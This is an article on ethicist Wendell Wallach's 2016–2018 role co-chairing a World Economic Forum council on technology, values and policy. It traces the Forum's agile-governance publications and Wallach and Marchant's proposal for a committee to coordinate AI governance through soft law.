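# Wendell Wallach and the World Economic Forum's council on technology, values and policy, 2016–2018

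## The Forum's expert councils and Wallach's appointment

Wendell Wallach is an American ethicist of technology, for many years a scholar at Yale University's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics. From 2016 to 2018 he co-chaired the Global Future Council on Technology, Values and Policy, one of 35 expert advisory groups that the World Economic Forum convened in 2016. The Forum, based in Geneva, is best known for its annual January meeting of political leaders, company executives, academics and campaigners in Davos, Switzerland. The council had no power to make rules, and very little of its work is public. It matters to the history of AI governance mostly because of Wallach, who used Forum meetings to argue that governments, companies and researchers needed some way to coordinate their oversight of AI.

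### How the councils work

The Forum describes itself as the international organisation for public-private cooperation. It cannot pass laws, regulate companies or commit states to anything. Its *Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2018) repeats the self-description and launched an initiative on "agile governance", meaning oversight that officials can revise quickly as a technology changes. "Fourth Industrial Revolution" is the Forum's name for the current wave of new technologies, including AI. From 2016 to 2018 the Forum's founder, Klaus Schwab, was its executive chairman. According to the Forum's *Leadership and Governance*, a Board of Trustees guards the organisation's mission and a Managing Board runs the organisation.

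The Forum's Global Future Councils replaced an earlier network of expert groups, the Global Agenda Councils. A Forum announcement reprinted in Travel Communication's *1,500 World Leaders and Experts to Tackle Global Challenges* (2014) describes the earlier network as some 1,500 volunteers serving two-year terms, in 86 groups for 2014–2016. The Global Future Councils were smaller, with 35 groups and a little over 700 people.

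The Forum's councils are "invite-only", according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *OII faculty to join World Economic Forum's Global Futures Councils* (2018), which announced that an Institute researcher would join a new council on values, ethics and innovation. The fullest account of how the councils work is the World Economic Forum's *The Network of Global Future Councils*, a concept note for the much later 2025–2026 term. According to the note, each council has about 20 experts and two co-chairs who are prominent in the field, and a Forum employee manages its operations and "deliverables". Members meet online through the term and once a year in the United Arab Emirates.

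Most of this was probably also true in 2016. Seven hundred people in 35 groups is again about 20 each, and Wallach's term ran for two years. It is less clear whether a Forum employee managed each council then. If so, that matters a good deal, because a paper from a council with a staff manager need not be the work of its co-chairs.

The new councils first met in Dubai on 13 and 14 November 2016. Schwab called the event "the biggest brainstorming meeting in the world", according to the World Economic Forum's live blog, *Annual Meeting of the Global Future Councils* (2016). The blog shows a wide agenda, including youth employment, self-driving cars, the growth of Gulf economies, and the future of the Paris climate agreement a few days after Donald Trump's election. Oversight of technology was one subject among many, but Schwab addressed it in his opening remarks, which the World Economic Forum's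 *UAE Minister Gergawi* (2016) reports. He argued that the world's problem was a lack of global governance, not globalisation itself, and asked for "new ways of agile cooperation" and agreement on common values.

The closing session came even closer to the subject of Wallach's council. According to the World Economic Forum (2016), Usha Rao-Monari, a water-company executive, told participants that people have to use technology within a framework of values. Erica Kochi of UNICEF's innovation arm warned that technologies designed without regard to education, health and jobs would serve only the better-off. Neither the opening nor the closing release mentions Wallach or the council.

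According to Heartfile's *World Economic Forum's Network of Global Future Councils* (2016), Sania Nishtar and Andre Goy, who co-chaired the council on health and healthcare, convened its members over the two days in Dubai and drew up a plan for further work. Wallach's council probably did something similar, but no public account of its session is known.

The councils were to produce ideas that might influence global, regional and industry agendas. The Forum planned to use those ideas in the programme of its Davos meeting two months later, in January 2017. A good idea from Dubai might become a panel at Davos, where a minister or chief executive might hear it and decide whether to act on it.

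By the second Dubai meeting, on 11 and 12 November 2017, the Forum had asked all 35 councils to help build a vision for 2030. The World Economic Forum's *The World in 2030* (2017) lists ten focus areas, including two in Wallach's field: models of governance for new technologies, and the values that should guide their development. The meeting's closing release, the World Economic Forum's *Annual Meeting of the Global Future Councils Ends with Pledge* (2017), reports that the council on cities had published a paper on uses of data, and that the council on human rights had drafted four principles for machine learning: active inclusion, fairness, a right to understanding, and access to redress. It also reports that the council on AI and robotics was writing an ethics curriculum and had agreed to advise the UAE's new AI ministry informally.

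That last arrangement is about as close to power as a council could get, and it still depended on a government that wanted the advice. Wallach's council is not on the list, but the omission means little because the release singles out only five of the 35 councils.

### From moral machines to governance

Wallach came to the ethics of technology from business. He said on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) that he had helped start two computer consulting companies, handed them over to the employees so he could write, and then accepted an invitation to a working group on technology and ethics at Yale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, later known for his work on superintelligence, had started the group with Bonnie Kaplan. Wallach eventually became its chair.

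His first book in the field, *Moral Machines* (2009), written with the philosopher Colin Allen, examined how engineers might build moral decision-making into computers and robots. It charted machines on two axes, autonomy and sensitivity to ethical considerations. A hammer has neither, a thermostat has a trace of both, and full moral agency is at the far end. Between the thermostat and full moral agency, the book distinguished "operational morality", where designers can foresee nearly every situation and program the response in advance, from "functional morality", where they cannot, so the machine needs ethical routines of its own.

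Wallach wrote *A Dangerous Master* (2015) as a primer because he had concluded that very few people understood the whole range of harms that new technologies might bring. It covered topics from synthetic biology to geoengineering and ended with a chapter on governance. While writing it, he exchanged ideas with Gary Marchant, a specialist in technology law at Arizona State University. The two later proposed a committee to coordinate oversight. In Wallach's view, his work had included bioethics, machine ethics and governance from the beginning, and only the emphasis changed.

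A September 2016 interview, published as Carnegie Council's *The Pros, Cons, and Ethical Dilemmas of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), shows Wallach's emphasis moving from engineering to institutions. He described a self-driving car that must either hit a group of children or drive off a bridge and kill its passenger. The interviewer, Stephanie Sy, raised the idea of an ethical dial that would let owners set the car to their own values. Wallach had proposed such a dial a few years earlier but now rejected it. He reasoned that fear of being sacrificed might put people off buying the cars, and that many more people would then die in ordinary crashes. He doubted that anyone should program the car to make the choice at all, and wanted the affected parties to agree on new norms together.

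Two difficulties prompted this concern with institutions. One is the *pacing problem*, in which a technology develops faster than the law and oversight meant to govern it. Self-driving cars, for instance, had already had accidents when Wallach described governments as "just beginning" to look at AI.

The *Collingridge dilemma*, which David Collingridge set out in a 1980 book, is that a technology is easiest to steer early, before anyone knows its effects, and hardest to steer once they are plain, because by then society has come to depend on it. Wallach's example is social media, which was part of everyday life before people saw how others could use it to undermine democracy. The Forum's own *Values, Ethics and Innovation* (Philbeck, Davis and Engtoft Larsen, 2018) also briefly states the dilemma.

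The pacing gap and Collingridge's dilemma call for different remedies. A legislature that worked twice as fast would narrow the pacing gap but do little about Collingridge's dilemma, since legislators would still be guessing about effects that had not yet appeared.

Wallach's answer relied on the difference between hard and soft law. *Hard law* is binding and enforceable, like the European Union's data protection regulation. *Soft law* covers standards, codes of conduct and similar rules that set expectations without direct legal force, such as a professional society's code for its engineers. Wallach told the Future of Life Institute that soft law is attractive because anyone can propose it and anyone can drop it when the technology moves on. However, rival bodies can issue competing rules, and there is seldom a way to punish people who ignore them, although an insurer can cancel the policy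 of a client who breaks its conditions and a society can expel a member.

In the September 2016 interview, at the start of his time as co-chair, Wallach called for a global infrastructure to keep AI and robotics beneficial. He wanted it to rely mainly on industry standards, professional codes, insurance and safer engineering, with penalties for wrongdoers and as little hard law as possible. He worried that rules written for current technology would soon be obsolete. By 2019 he put more stress on the importance of hard law and regulators where a rule needs enforcement.

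### The council on paper

The council's name is secure. The World Economic Forum's *Wendell Wallach*, his profile on the organisation's website, lists him as co-chair of the "Global Future Council on Technology, Values and Policy". A different form appears in the World Economic Forum's *A glimpse into the future of technology, values and policy* (2017), a July 2017 page for a podcast interview, where the body is the "Council on the Future of Technology, Values and Policy". This is almost certainly the same council. The episode list of that podcast, the World Economic Forum's *A Glimpse into the Future*, has a "Council on the Future of Blockchain", a "Council on the Future of Computing" and so on through the series, so the variant looks like house style. (The list dates Wallach's episode to May 2018, along with many others, which points to a bulk upload and not to a second interview.)

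The evidence for the dates is reasonably good. Sy introduced Wallach in September 2016 as "recently named" co-chair, so he was appointed before the first Dubai meeting. According to a biography from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, the Forum appointed him for the 2016–2018 term. A later speaker page from the OECD's *GFTech* has almost the same wording. Both evidently draw on a shared text, of the sort that speakers send to conference organisers, which is a reason to count them as one source.

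There is much less evidence about the council's remit. No public document sets out its tasks, as a mandate normally would. The closest thing to a statement of purpose is three questions that introduce the 2017 podcast: what ethical dilemmas new technologies will create, what values should drive their development, and how policy can protect the most important values from unintended effects. The questions fit the council's name well and are a fair guide to its subject, but they are promotional copy for an interview with one of its chairs.

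The only other identifiable member is Andrew Maynard, a professor at Arizona State University who works on the risks of emerging technologies. His *Curriculum Vitae* (Maynard, 2025) lists the council for 2016–2017, followed by the Forum's council on agile governance for 2017–2019. He had previously chaired one of the Global Agenda Councils and co-chaired another. He may have moved in 2017 because he preferred the new subject or because the Forum reshuffled its experts halfway through the term, but the CV gives no reason. There is no reliable public record of the remaining members, including the second co-chair implied by the title "co-chair".

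An earlier Forum council on values produced a paper in 2016. *Values and the Fourth Industrial Revolution* argued that a world of growing complexity needs an understanding of shared human values. Its published summary looks back on the work of the Forum's existing expert councils and announces that their framework "now shifts" to a new one organised around global systems such as trade, energy or education. The paper therefore belongs to the end of the old network and is better read as background to Wallach's council than as its first publication, although the title and year could suggest otherwise.

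Biographies and profile pages, including the Forum's own, establish that Wallach held the post, but they are poor evidence for anything else. The Forum's profile of him still listed the co-chairmanship as if it were current in 2026, eight years after the term ended. None of these pages mentions a meeting he led, a paper he drafted or a recommendation the council adopted. Wallach described his part in Forum events to the Future of Life Institute, but he was talking about discussions at Davos, not council sessions. Organisers there would ask him to be a "fire-starter" on subjects as far apart as food security and the law of the ocean.

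## What the Forum published, and what can be credited to the council

In 2018 the Forum published a book and two white papers on the council's subject. Klaus Schwab and Nicholas Davis, then the Forum's head of society and innovation, wrote the book, *Shaping the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, which the Forum released that January, just before the Davos meeting (World Economic Forum, 2018). The clearest public link to the council is a single sentence about the Forum's Center for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which had opened in San Francisco in March 2017 to develop and test ways of governing new technologies. Schwab and Davis write that the Center was using the Forum's expert councils to explore agile governance, and they single out Wallach's council by name.

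This is good evidence that the council worked on agile governance, because both authors were senior enough at the Forum to know. It does not show that the council wrote anything. (The wording comes from the book's American edition, which refers to events of mid-2018 in the past tense, so it may be some months later than the January text.)

Wallach is named in the same chapter, in a list of nine models that governments might explore or pilot. One model is support for global coordinating bodies, and Schwab and Davis give the governance coordinating committee as an example. Wallach's idea had therefore reached a book co-written by the Forum's founder, but Schwab and Davis credit it to Marchant and Wallach, two academics who had proposed it elsewhere, and not to the council.

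The white papers offer less evidence of the council's role. The Forum's page for *Agile Governance* (2018) names no authors and no council. *Values, Ethics and Innovation*, by Philbeck and two other Forum staff members, does not mention the council or Wallach in its text.

| Publication | Date | Named authors | Credit to the council or Wallach | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwab and Davis | January 2018; American edition later | Klaus Schwab, Nicholas Davis | Council named as a place where the Center explored agile governance; Wallach credited with Marchant for the coordinating committee | Leaders can still shape new technologies if they attend to governance and values early |
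| *Agile Governance* | January or 24 April 2018 | None on the Forum's page | None on the Forum's page | Policymaking should adapt as fast as technology and involve more than governments |
| Philbeck and colleagues | 6 August 2018 | Thomas Philbeck, Nicholas Davis, Anne Marie Engtoft Larsen | None | Technologies carry values, so developers should consider values throughout the process |

### Agile governance

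The Forum defines agile governance as "adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable policymaking" that no longer belongs to governments alone. Urenio Watch's *Agile Governance Reimagining Policy-making in the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2018) summarises the paper and gives a longer definition, which adds a continual readiness to move through change quickly, learn from it, and provide value to the "end-user". Broekaert and Espinel (2018), in *How can policy keep pace with the Fourth Industrial Revolution?*, trace the idea to software development, where teams release a product early and keep revising it. This origin may explain the term "end-user".

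The case for it is the pacing problem. Schwab and Davis add that new technologies cross too many national and regulatory borders for the usual cycle of policymaking. At the book's launch, Schwab compared the situation to climate change. Engineering News' *Governments need to respond nimbly to tech advances, says WEF founder* quotes him as saying that the world took more than a decade to develop a collective response to climate change, and that a similar delay here would mean losing any chance to influence the technologies.

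*How governance is changing in the 4IR* (Elmi and Davis, 2018) presents two main tools, policy labs and regulatory sandboxes. A policy lab is a protected unit inside government with permission to try new ways of making policy. Denmark's MindLab, founded in 2002, was one of the first. A regulatory sandbox lets companies test a product under supervision before the permanent rules exist. The paper gives Sweden's arrangements for testing self-driving vehicles in Gothenburg as an example. It also describes CrowdLaw, a platform on which the public can help write legislation.

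Schwab and Davis concede that public policymaking is often slow on purpose, so that more people have a say, and that governments should sometimes stop and deliberate. They cite the white paper's point that agile governance should not sacrifice rigour, effectiveness or representativeness for speed alone. Neither the definition nor the list of tools helps an official decide when to act quickly and when to deliberate.

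The phrase "agile governance" is older than Wallach's council. Schwab and Davis say that the concept drew on the Agile Manifesto, a statement of principles for software developers, and on a report by the Forum's earlier Global Agenda Council on the Future of Software and Society. That council, which sat from 2014 to 2016, also wrote *A Call for Agile Governance Principles*. By November 2017 the idea had become a headline message of the second Dubai meeting (Alrawi, 2017, *WEF gathers experts in the UAE to brainstorm on building a vision for 2030*). Two months later Elmi and Davis listed the white paper as further reading in their article on the Forum's agile governance initiative.

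The paper has been dated to January 2018, but the Forum's page gives 24 April. The Forum most likely prepared it for Davos and posted or reposted it in the spring. Davos had a session on the subject on 25 January. The speakers in the World Economic Forum's *Agile Governance in the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2018) include the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the human rights expert Kenneth Roth, but not Wallach.

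Another possible source of some of the work that looks like a natural product of Wallach's council is the separate council on agile governance, which Maynard joined while Wallach's was still running. Witter and Samant later signed *Agile governance how to keep pace with technology* as co-chairs of a council with that name.

Wallach's council may well have contributed to the white paper. The subject and dates fit, and according to the book, the council was closely involved in the Forum's work on agile governance. This does not establish that the council wrote the paper. The paper's acknowledgements would be better evidence, but the Forum's public page does not reproduce them. Unless a credit line is found, it is safest to describe the paper as a Forum publication on a topic the council was also exploring.

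The question matters partly because later work built on the paper. In *Agile Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2020), a guide for regulators, the World Economic Forum builds on it and urges them to replace "regulate-and-forget" with "adapt-and-learn". Callanan and Dušek (2021), in *Here's how agile governance could help manage global uncertainty*, describe a group of governments that had signed an "Agile Nations Charter" to make policy in this way. In July 2025 the World Economic Forum (2025) presented a new platform for regulators and innovators as an extension of the same work, though it misdated the paper to 2020.

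### Where values enter a technology

*Values, Ethics and Innovation* expands on the book's call for leaders to act on values. Philbeck and colleagues begin by rejecting two views that they think most business leaders and senior policymakers hold. The first is that technologies are mere tools, which would let their makers blame users for any harm. The second is that technological progress drives history and nobody can steer it, which would leave nobody responsible.

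They argue instead that people build values into technologies, which then shape what people can choose. Their main example is the car. At the start of the twentieth century, steam, electric and petrol vehicles all looked like plausible replacements for the horse. Petrol won because of investment, business models and political decisions, and engineers then had much more reason to improve petrol engines than the alternatives. Cities spread out to suit drivers and became harder to cross on foot. Philbeck and colleagues stress that none of this was inevitable, because it depended heavily on tax incentives and the choice between roads and public transport.

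If people build values in, there must be moments when they do it. Schwab and Davis identify nine such "inflection points", and the white paper's diagram has ten:

- educational curricula
- entrepreneurial values
- fundraising and investing
- organisational culture
- decision-making and priority setting
- operational methodologies
- economic incentive structures
- product design
- technical architecture
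- societal resistance

The addition is entrepreneurial values. Schwab and Davis think investors are especially neglected, since they could ask about social effects before a product exists. Regulators most often have to deal with values at the point of societal resistance, and Schwab and Davis think people have missed earlier chances by then.

Wallach uses the phrase "inflection point", as do others who worked on the same problem at the Forum, but the evidence doesn't support attributing their use of it to him. Philbeck and colleagues refer readers to Schwab and Davis for the term, and the values chapter of Schwab and Davis's book introduces it without mentioning Wallach or the council. The meanings also differ. Wallach means a period in a technology's history when its effects have become visible but people can still redirect it. The Forum means points in the development process, most of which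 come before there are any effects to see. For example, a university that adds ethics to an engineering degree is at one of the Forum's inflection points, but probably not near one of Wallach's.

For use at these points, the white paper sets out six tasks that need tools:

1. *Involve others.* Bring users and citizens into development, for instance with methods from the British government's Open Policy Making toolkit.
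2. *Surface assumptions.* Find out where people disagree without realising it.
3. *Determine consequences.* Use foresight methods such as scenario planning.
4. *Align incentives.* Make responsible development pay at critical moments.
5. *Facilitate decisions.* Give leaders practical help in weighing risks and benefits.
6. *Maintain flexibility.* Respond when a technology grows in unexpected ways, as when critics compare apps to slot machines.

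The list is uneven. The authors cite a British government toolkit for foresight, but they name no particular tool for surfacing assumptions or facilitating decisions, the two areas where a manager would probably want the most help. They also admit that developers often treat the existing methods for aligning incentives as optional.

The last part of the paper calls for new institutions or changes to existing ones. Philbeck and colleagues write that existing institutions tend to act periodically, monitor from the top down and rely on penalties. Better ones would act when needed, revise their principles as new cases came up and work through influence. They would protect responsible innovation, set fair rules for competition, look after vulnerable groups and manage systemic risks. Philbeck and colleagues do not say who should set up or pay for such a body, or what powers it would have.

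The white paper was the obvious place to mention the governance coordinating committee, but it does not discuss the proposal, and its bibliography lists nothing by Wallach or Marchant. Davis knew of the proposal, because he co-wrote both the paper and the book. The omission suggests that the committee was one idea among many at the Forum, even on the subject Wallach was there to advise on.

### The council on values, ethics and innovation

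The Forum's new Global Future Council on Values, Ethics and Innovation met in Dubai in November 2018, with Marchant among its members. The white paper of the same name came out three months before that meeting, and its introduction describes it as part of a Forum project that also had that name, though a reader could easily take the paper for the council's work.

There is no known announcement that the new council replaced Wallach's, although the timing fits, since Wallach's term ended in 2018, and both councils dealt with values in technology. The new name leaves out policy, which by then was the agile governance council's subject, so the Forum may have divided the old council's subject in two. A present-day council, described on the World Economic Forum's *Global Future Council on the Future of Technology Policy* page, again asks how policy and institutions should change so that technologies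 can spread responsibly.

The new council's work is somewhat easier to trace. The World Economic Forum's *Policymakers can ensure the 4IR is fairer than the last three* (2019) presents the council's vision. It quotes the economist Paul Romer's remark that technology is not like the weather and doesn't "just happen to us", which is the white paper's second objection in plainer words. During the Covid-19 pandemic the council also produced advice for start-ups and other small companies. The booklet, *Values, Ethics and 'The Great Reset'*, is credited to Hilary Sutcliffe, who had co-written a section on human rights for Schwab and Davis's book, and "the members" of the council.

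That signature helps in judging the earlier papers, because it shows that the Forum credited councils for their publications, as it had with the software council before 2016. *Values, Ethics and Innovation*, for example, lists three staff members on its title page and mentions no council anywhere in the text, so the staff most likely wrote it.

### The papers as guidance

A ministry could use the material on agile governance to change how it regulates. A transport ministry that has to approve delivery drones would usually set limits on weight, speed and equipment, then wait years to revise them. Broekaert and Espinel point to Rwanda, where the government worked with the Forum on rules that consider a drone's mission as well as its physical specifications. A ministry that followed this example would start from the purpose of a flight, test the rule in a trial and change it if it missed its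 goal.

The advice covers power in less detail, including who decides when a sandbox closes and what happens to a company whose trial goes badly. Many of Broekaert and Espinel's examples also rely on industry to write its own standards or to act first. In Nigeria, they report, Dell, HP, Microsoft Mobile and Philips joined in 2011 to build a recycling system for electronics, and regulation followed once the system was taking shape. Espinel was the head of BSA, a trade association for software companies, which may help to explain the choice of examples, though it does not make them wrong.

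The most usable part of *Values, Ethics and Innovation* for a company is its set of ten questions for developers, including whose values are driving a technology, which groups might lose out and what recourse those people would have. In the paper's example of a hidden assumption, a city plans a network of air-quality sensors and assumes that every resident will welcome the data, but homeowners in a poor district may fear that bad readings will lower the value of their houses. A firm that asked who might lose out would probably discover this before installation, and it might consult the residents or change how it published the data. If the residents still objected, the firm could not use the questions to decide whether to go ahead, and a firm that never asked them would face no penalty.

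Both the book and the white paper cite the European Union's data protection regulation as an example of values in practice, because it requires companies to consider privacy from the design stage. But the regulation is hard law from a conventional legislature, which makes it an odd model for authors who want institutions to rely less on penalties. It also suggests that at least some values need a legal requirement behind them.

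Broekaert and Espinel come closest to saying who should coordinate the many bodies that write standards. They propose that governments act as "super-regulators" that authorise private standard-setters and judge them by results. This could work within one country, but an AI system sold in fifty countries would still face fifty super-regulators, and the proposal doesn't make any of them responsible for sharing information with the others.

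## Wallach's case for coordinating AI governance

Even if fifty countries each had a super-regulator, someone would still have to tell each regulator what the others were doing. Wallach and Marchant had been proposing a body to do this since before the Forum appointed Wallach. Their *governance coordinating committee* would keep track of everyone involved in overseeing a technology, look for problems that nobody was handling, and bring together the people who could handle them, without making rules itself.

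Marchant and Wallach presented the idea in *Governing the Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2013) at a conference in Phoenix. They developed it in *Coordinating Technology Governance* (2015), an article in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology* that covered new technologies in general, with the United States in mind. During Wallach's term at the Forum, they applied it to AI and made it international in *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model* (2018). *Toward the agile and comprehensive international governance of AI and robotics* (2019) is a four-page version they wrote for an engineering journal.

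### Why regulators fall short

Wallach and Marchant think AI is too broad for any one regulator because it raises questions about weapons, privacy, bias, competition, jobs and much else, across industries and borders. In 2015 they contrasted new technologies with older problems such as asbestos in workplaces, where a single agency could deal with a fairly small group of companies. They added that regulators struggled even with those older problems, and that thousands of untested chemicals were still on sale.

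The authors also thought the pacing problem was getting worse, because legislatures, agencies and courts were slowing down while AI was speeding up. The 2019 version is the most pessimistic, concluding that conventional regulation will either come too late or be obsolete almost as soon as officials finish it.

Codes, standards and voluntary schemes can fill some of the gaps in governance, but they multiply. The 2015 article's main example is nanotechnology. In the 2000s, US agencies, a think tank, university centres, several standards bodies, and DuPont, in a joint scheme with an environmental group, all worked on its governance. Marchant and Wallach counted over a dozen significant soft-law programmes and argued that, without coordination, the work never reached the critical mass to make a real difference.

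A coordinating committee directly addresses only this last problem. It would not make legislatures faster, and it helps with slow lawmaking only where soft law can replace legislation.

### What a committee would do

Wallach and Marchant compare the committee to an orchestra's conductor, who plays no instrument but keeps the players together. (The comparison is a little generous, since the players have already agreed to follow the conductor.) For AI, its work would include:

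- collecting every significant programme and proposal for governing AI in one place
- finding gaps, overlaps and contradictions among them
- warning of new problems that no programme covers
- scoring programmes against their own stated goals
- giving journalists and the public reliable information
- bringing the parties together to negotiate when a problem has no owner

The coordinating committee would work in the open with the interested parties, who might number in the hundreds. It would not change regulators' authority or produce new data, and it would not have to reach a consensus. The 2015 article contrasts it with the expert committees of the US National Research Council, in which 12 to 20 specialists with no direct stake in a question meet partly in private and write an agreed report.

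When the committee found a gap, it would try the least coercive remedy first. According to the 2018 paper, it would look for an engineering fix or a change in social norms before turning to soft law or regulation. The 2013 slides more bluntly describe a committee "mandated to avoid regulation where possible". Marchant and Wallach later suggested that the committee could use this preference as leverage, by urging an industry to police itself and pointing out that any law the committee proposed instead would be more bureaucratic. This would work only if legislators listened to the committee.

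The authors are less specific about who would sit on it. In 2015 they wanted a respected leader and suggested that retired figures from business, government, the military or universities might found it. A steering group would represent government, industry, campaign groups, scientists and the public. By 2018 they also wanted a global committee to speak for poorer countries, including people without a stable government. They wrote that Europe, North America, Japan and South Korea dominated the discussion of AI's risks, although China's technology companies already rivalled American ones.

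### Giving soft law some force

In 2015 Marchant and Wallach conceded that soft law is generally unenforceable. The main addition in 2018 was a set of indirect ways to enforce it.

One way to enforce a code of practice for AI companies is through the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The agency can act against deceptive business practices, and it treats a company's breach of its own public commitments as deception. If a committee persuaded companies to sign a code, the agency could pursue any signatory that broke it.

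Courts could also let a company cite its compliance with a recognised private standard as a partial defence, and let an injured person cite a company's failure to meet one as evidence of carelessness. Insurers already required some nanotechnology companies to manage their risks actively as a condition of cover. Governments and large firms could buy only from suppliers that met a standard, as many do with the ISO 9000 standards for quality management. Journals and research funders could reject work that breached professional codes.

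These pressures are real and require no new statute. But enforcement through consumer protection law depends on a company having made a promise, which gives careless companies a reason not to sign one. Courts and insurers could still put pressure on such companies, but only where injured people have a realistic chance of suing. The authors' legal examples are mostly American, and they accept that a government's power to apply such pressure will vary by country.

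### National and global committees

The 2018 plan begins with a global committee and several independent national or regional ones, such as a pan-Arab committee. Wallach and Marchant divide the work by problem. For example, only an international agreement can settle whether to restrict autonomous weapons, while countries and even individual states were already writing their own rules for self-driving cars.

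For much of what falls in between, the global committee would publish best practices that countries could adapt to their own law and culture. Wallach thought this would help poorer countries most, because many cannot develop such rules themselves. Over time the practices might become de facto international standards. The committee could sit inside the United Nations or be a new non-governmental organisation, and an international congress would prepare for its creation.

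### Inflection points and a fatal crash

At an AI summit in Geneva on 8 June 2017, Wallach explained when such a body should act. ITU's *Ethical Development of AI* (2017) is a rough live transcript of what he said. He began with Collingridge's dilemma but thought people still had a chance to act. Between the early and late stages of a technology's development, he argued, there are *inflection points*, when its effects have started to show and society does not yet depend on it. He thought it was difficult both to recognise these moments and to choose the right response.

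Wallach said AI had just reached two inflection points. One was bias in the results of systems that learn from skewed data. The other was that nobody could explain how learning systems arrived at their outputs, which made accidents hard to investigate and raised the question of whether to deploy these systems at all.

The moderator asked whether a system that could not explain itself was too dangerous to use. Wallach thought it depended on the case. If a learning algorithm helps self-driving cars interpret their surroundings and total deaths fall, few people will mind that it cannot explain itself. But if a car kills a pedestrian in a situation that an alert human driver would have handled, investigators must at least be able to find out what happened. He added that a system that learned to explain itself might, like a person, make up its reasons afterwards.

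Wallach and Marchant do not apply their model to this crash, but the 2018 paper describes the model in enough detail to try. A committee would first find out who was already working on the problem, including standards bodies, transport ministries and university researchers. If it found good methods for testing cars before sale but no agreement on what a car must record for investigators, that lack of agreement would be the gap.

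An engineering remedy might be a recorder that stores what the sensors detected and how the software classified it. If the recorder proved feasible, the committee could promote a code committing manufacturers to install it and release its data after a death. The Federal Trade Commission could pursue an American signatory that withheld the data. A victim's family could cite the code against a manufacturer that had never signed, and insurers could refuse to cover cars without a recorder. The global committee would offer the code to other countries. If manufacturers still refused, the committee would recommend legislation.

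The model is weakest at the start of this story. The first crash happens before any code exists, and the committee, unlike a court or a regulator with legal powers, cannot make the manufacturer hand over its data. Even with a recorder, investigators might learn what the system did but not why.

The paper offers a tougher option for cases like this. It argues that if the law always held some person or company responsible for harm that a machine causes, manufacturers would avoid selling systems whose safety they could not guarantee. That is probably right, but the deterrent would be hard law.

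### Two versions of agile governance

The Forum's agile governance is mostly about how governments make policy, with tools such as policy labs and regulatory sandboxes. Its January 2018 session at Davos was about how leaders could respond faster while keeping the process inclusive and trustworthy, according to the Forum. Wallach also wanted speed and inclusion, but he expected them to come from soft law and a body outside the regulators, with a view of the whole field.

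In the example of the car, a sandbox would let a transport ministry supervise a trial and stop it after a death. A coordinating committee could do neither, but it could tell other ministries what the trial had found. The two would complement each other quite well, and Wallach and Marchant presented their committee as supporting the Forum and other organisations rather than competing with them.

Wallach may have taken some of his vocabulary from the Forum. In 2013 and 2015 he and Marchant called their approach "nimble". The 2018 paper has "agile" in its title and refers in its first sentence to a Fourth Industrial Revolution, the Forum's signature phrase. "Agile" was a common word by then, so this is only weak evidence.

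### What Wallach did at the Forum

Wallach told the Future of Life Institute in 2019 that when he opened Davos discussions on unrelated subjects, he would outline the committee model in a few minutes. He wanted people to think about other ways of managing a technology before turning to laws and regulators. Whenever he and Marchant described the model, people called it a great idea and said somebody should do it, but it "wasn't being taken up".

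Wallach was promoting a congress on AI governance at the time, so he had reason to stress how well people had received the idea. His admission that nobody had acted on it is probably more reliable, because he had much less reason to invent it.

Forum pages confirm that Wallach took part in its events but include little of what he said. On 20 January 2017 he joined a Davos panel on driverless cars with Carlos Ghosn of Renault-Nissan, Paul Jacobs of the chipmaker Qualcomm, and the EU's transport commissioner, Violeta Bulc. The session page, the World Economic Forum's *Shifting Gears to Driverless* (2017), lists ethics among the panel's topics and has no recording. In an article for the Forum with the same title, Horch (2017) quotes Ghosn's prediction of truly driverless cars by 2021 or 2022 and does not settle who should pay when one crashes. The question of who should pay was close to Wallach's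 subject, but Horch does not quote him.

The World Economic Forum's page for the July 2017 podcast gives the interview questions but not Wallach's answers. He also spoke on panels about AI in June 2017 and May 2018, but at summits the ITU hosted in Geneva, not at Forum meetings.

The 2018 paper's reference list includes an article by Wallach for the Forum called "How to Keep AI from Slipping Beyond Our Control". According to the entry, Forum members could read a draft in autumn 2017, and the final text was due on the public website in January 2018. No published version has been found.

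Wallach gave a talk at Geneva's Graduate Institute in May 2018 with the same title as his article. Digital Watch's *How to keep AI from slipping beyond our control* (2018) reports that he described coordinating committees as good-faith brokers and said that soft governance was essential, while laws and treaties mainly set outer limits. His article probably made a similar case. If so, it is the best sign that he put the proposal to Forum members in writing.

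Papers and recollections like these show what Wallach argued and when, and that he already had the idea for the committee when he joined the council. They cannot establish that anyone at the Forum changed course because of him, which would take minutes, drafts or an account from someone he persuaded.

Citations are only slightly better evidence. In an OECD report, Winickoff (2018) cites Marchant and Wallach for the view that digital technologies may be a turning point for governance. This shows that he had read them, but he already supported coordination. Their 2015 article mentioned his call for a committee to coordinate research on geoengineering.

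### Authority and money

A committee that can only advise is easy to ignore. Marchant and Wallach replied in 2015 that it would gain influence by being credible and useful. They argued that companies would want to know which products the public was likely to accept, and that legislators would trust a body that had tried milder remedies first. They admitted that this was circular, since influence, authority and credibility depend on one another, and hoped that respected founders would get the process started. Such founders might get people to listen to the committee, but a company would still have little reason to follow advice that cost it money.

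Another difficulty, raised in the 2018 paper, is that existing institutions guard their territory and will stay away from a body that seems likely to take over their ideas and authority. The committee therefore has to look weak enough for those institutions to join but strong enough for companies to obey. The paper's best answer is indirect enforcement, which relies on courts, insurers and agencies instead of the committee.

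Funding could also compromise the committee. An earlier body, the International Council on Nanotechnology, relied mainly on industry members who paid $50,000 a year, which made some campaign groups reluctant to take part. Marchant and Wallach thought industry fees alone would probably be a poor model. They suggested funding the committee through legislation, a private foundation or an arrangement like that of the Health Effects Institute, which the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry fund jointly. If industry did pay, neutral experts could distribute the money. Three years later, Marchant and Wallach were still asking who would fund the committee, hire its staff and judge its work, and left the answers to negotiation.

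They expected some readers to find this "hopelessly naive". They replied that governments and private institutions can carry out complicated plans once they see the need, though too often this happens only after a tragedy.

### Thierer's case for letting innovation proceed

Adam Thierer, an American writer on innovation policy, reviewed Wallach's *A Dangerous Master* shortly before the two were due to discuss their books in Washington. His review, *Wendell Wallach on the Challenge of Engineering Better Technology Ethics* (Technology Liberation Front, 2016), is friendly, but he disagrees with Wallach about where policy should start. Thierer favours "permissionless innovation", allowing new technologies by default and dealing with problems as they appear.

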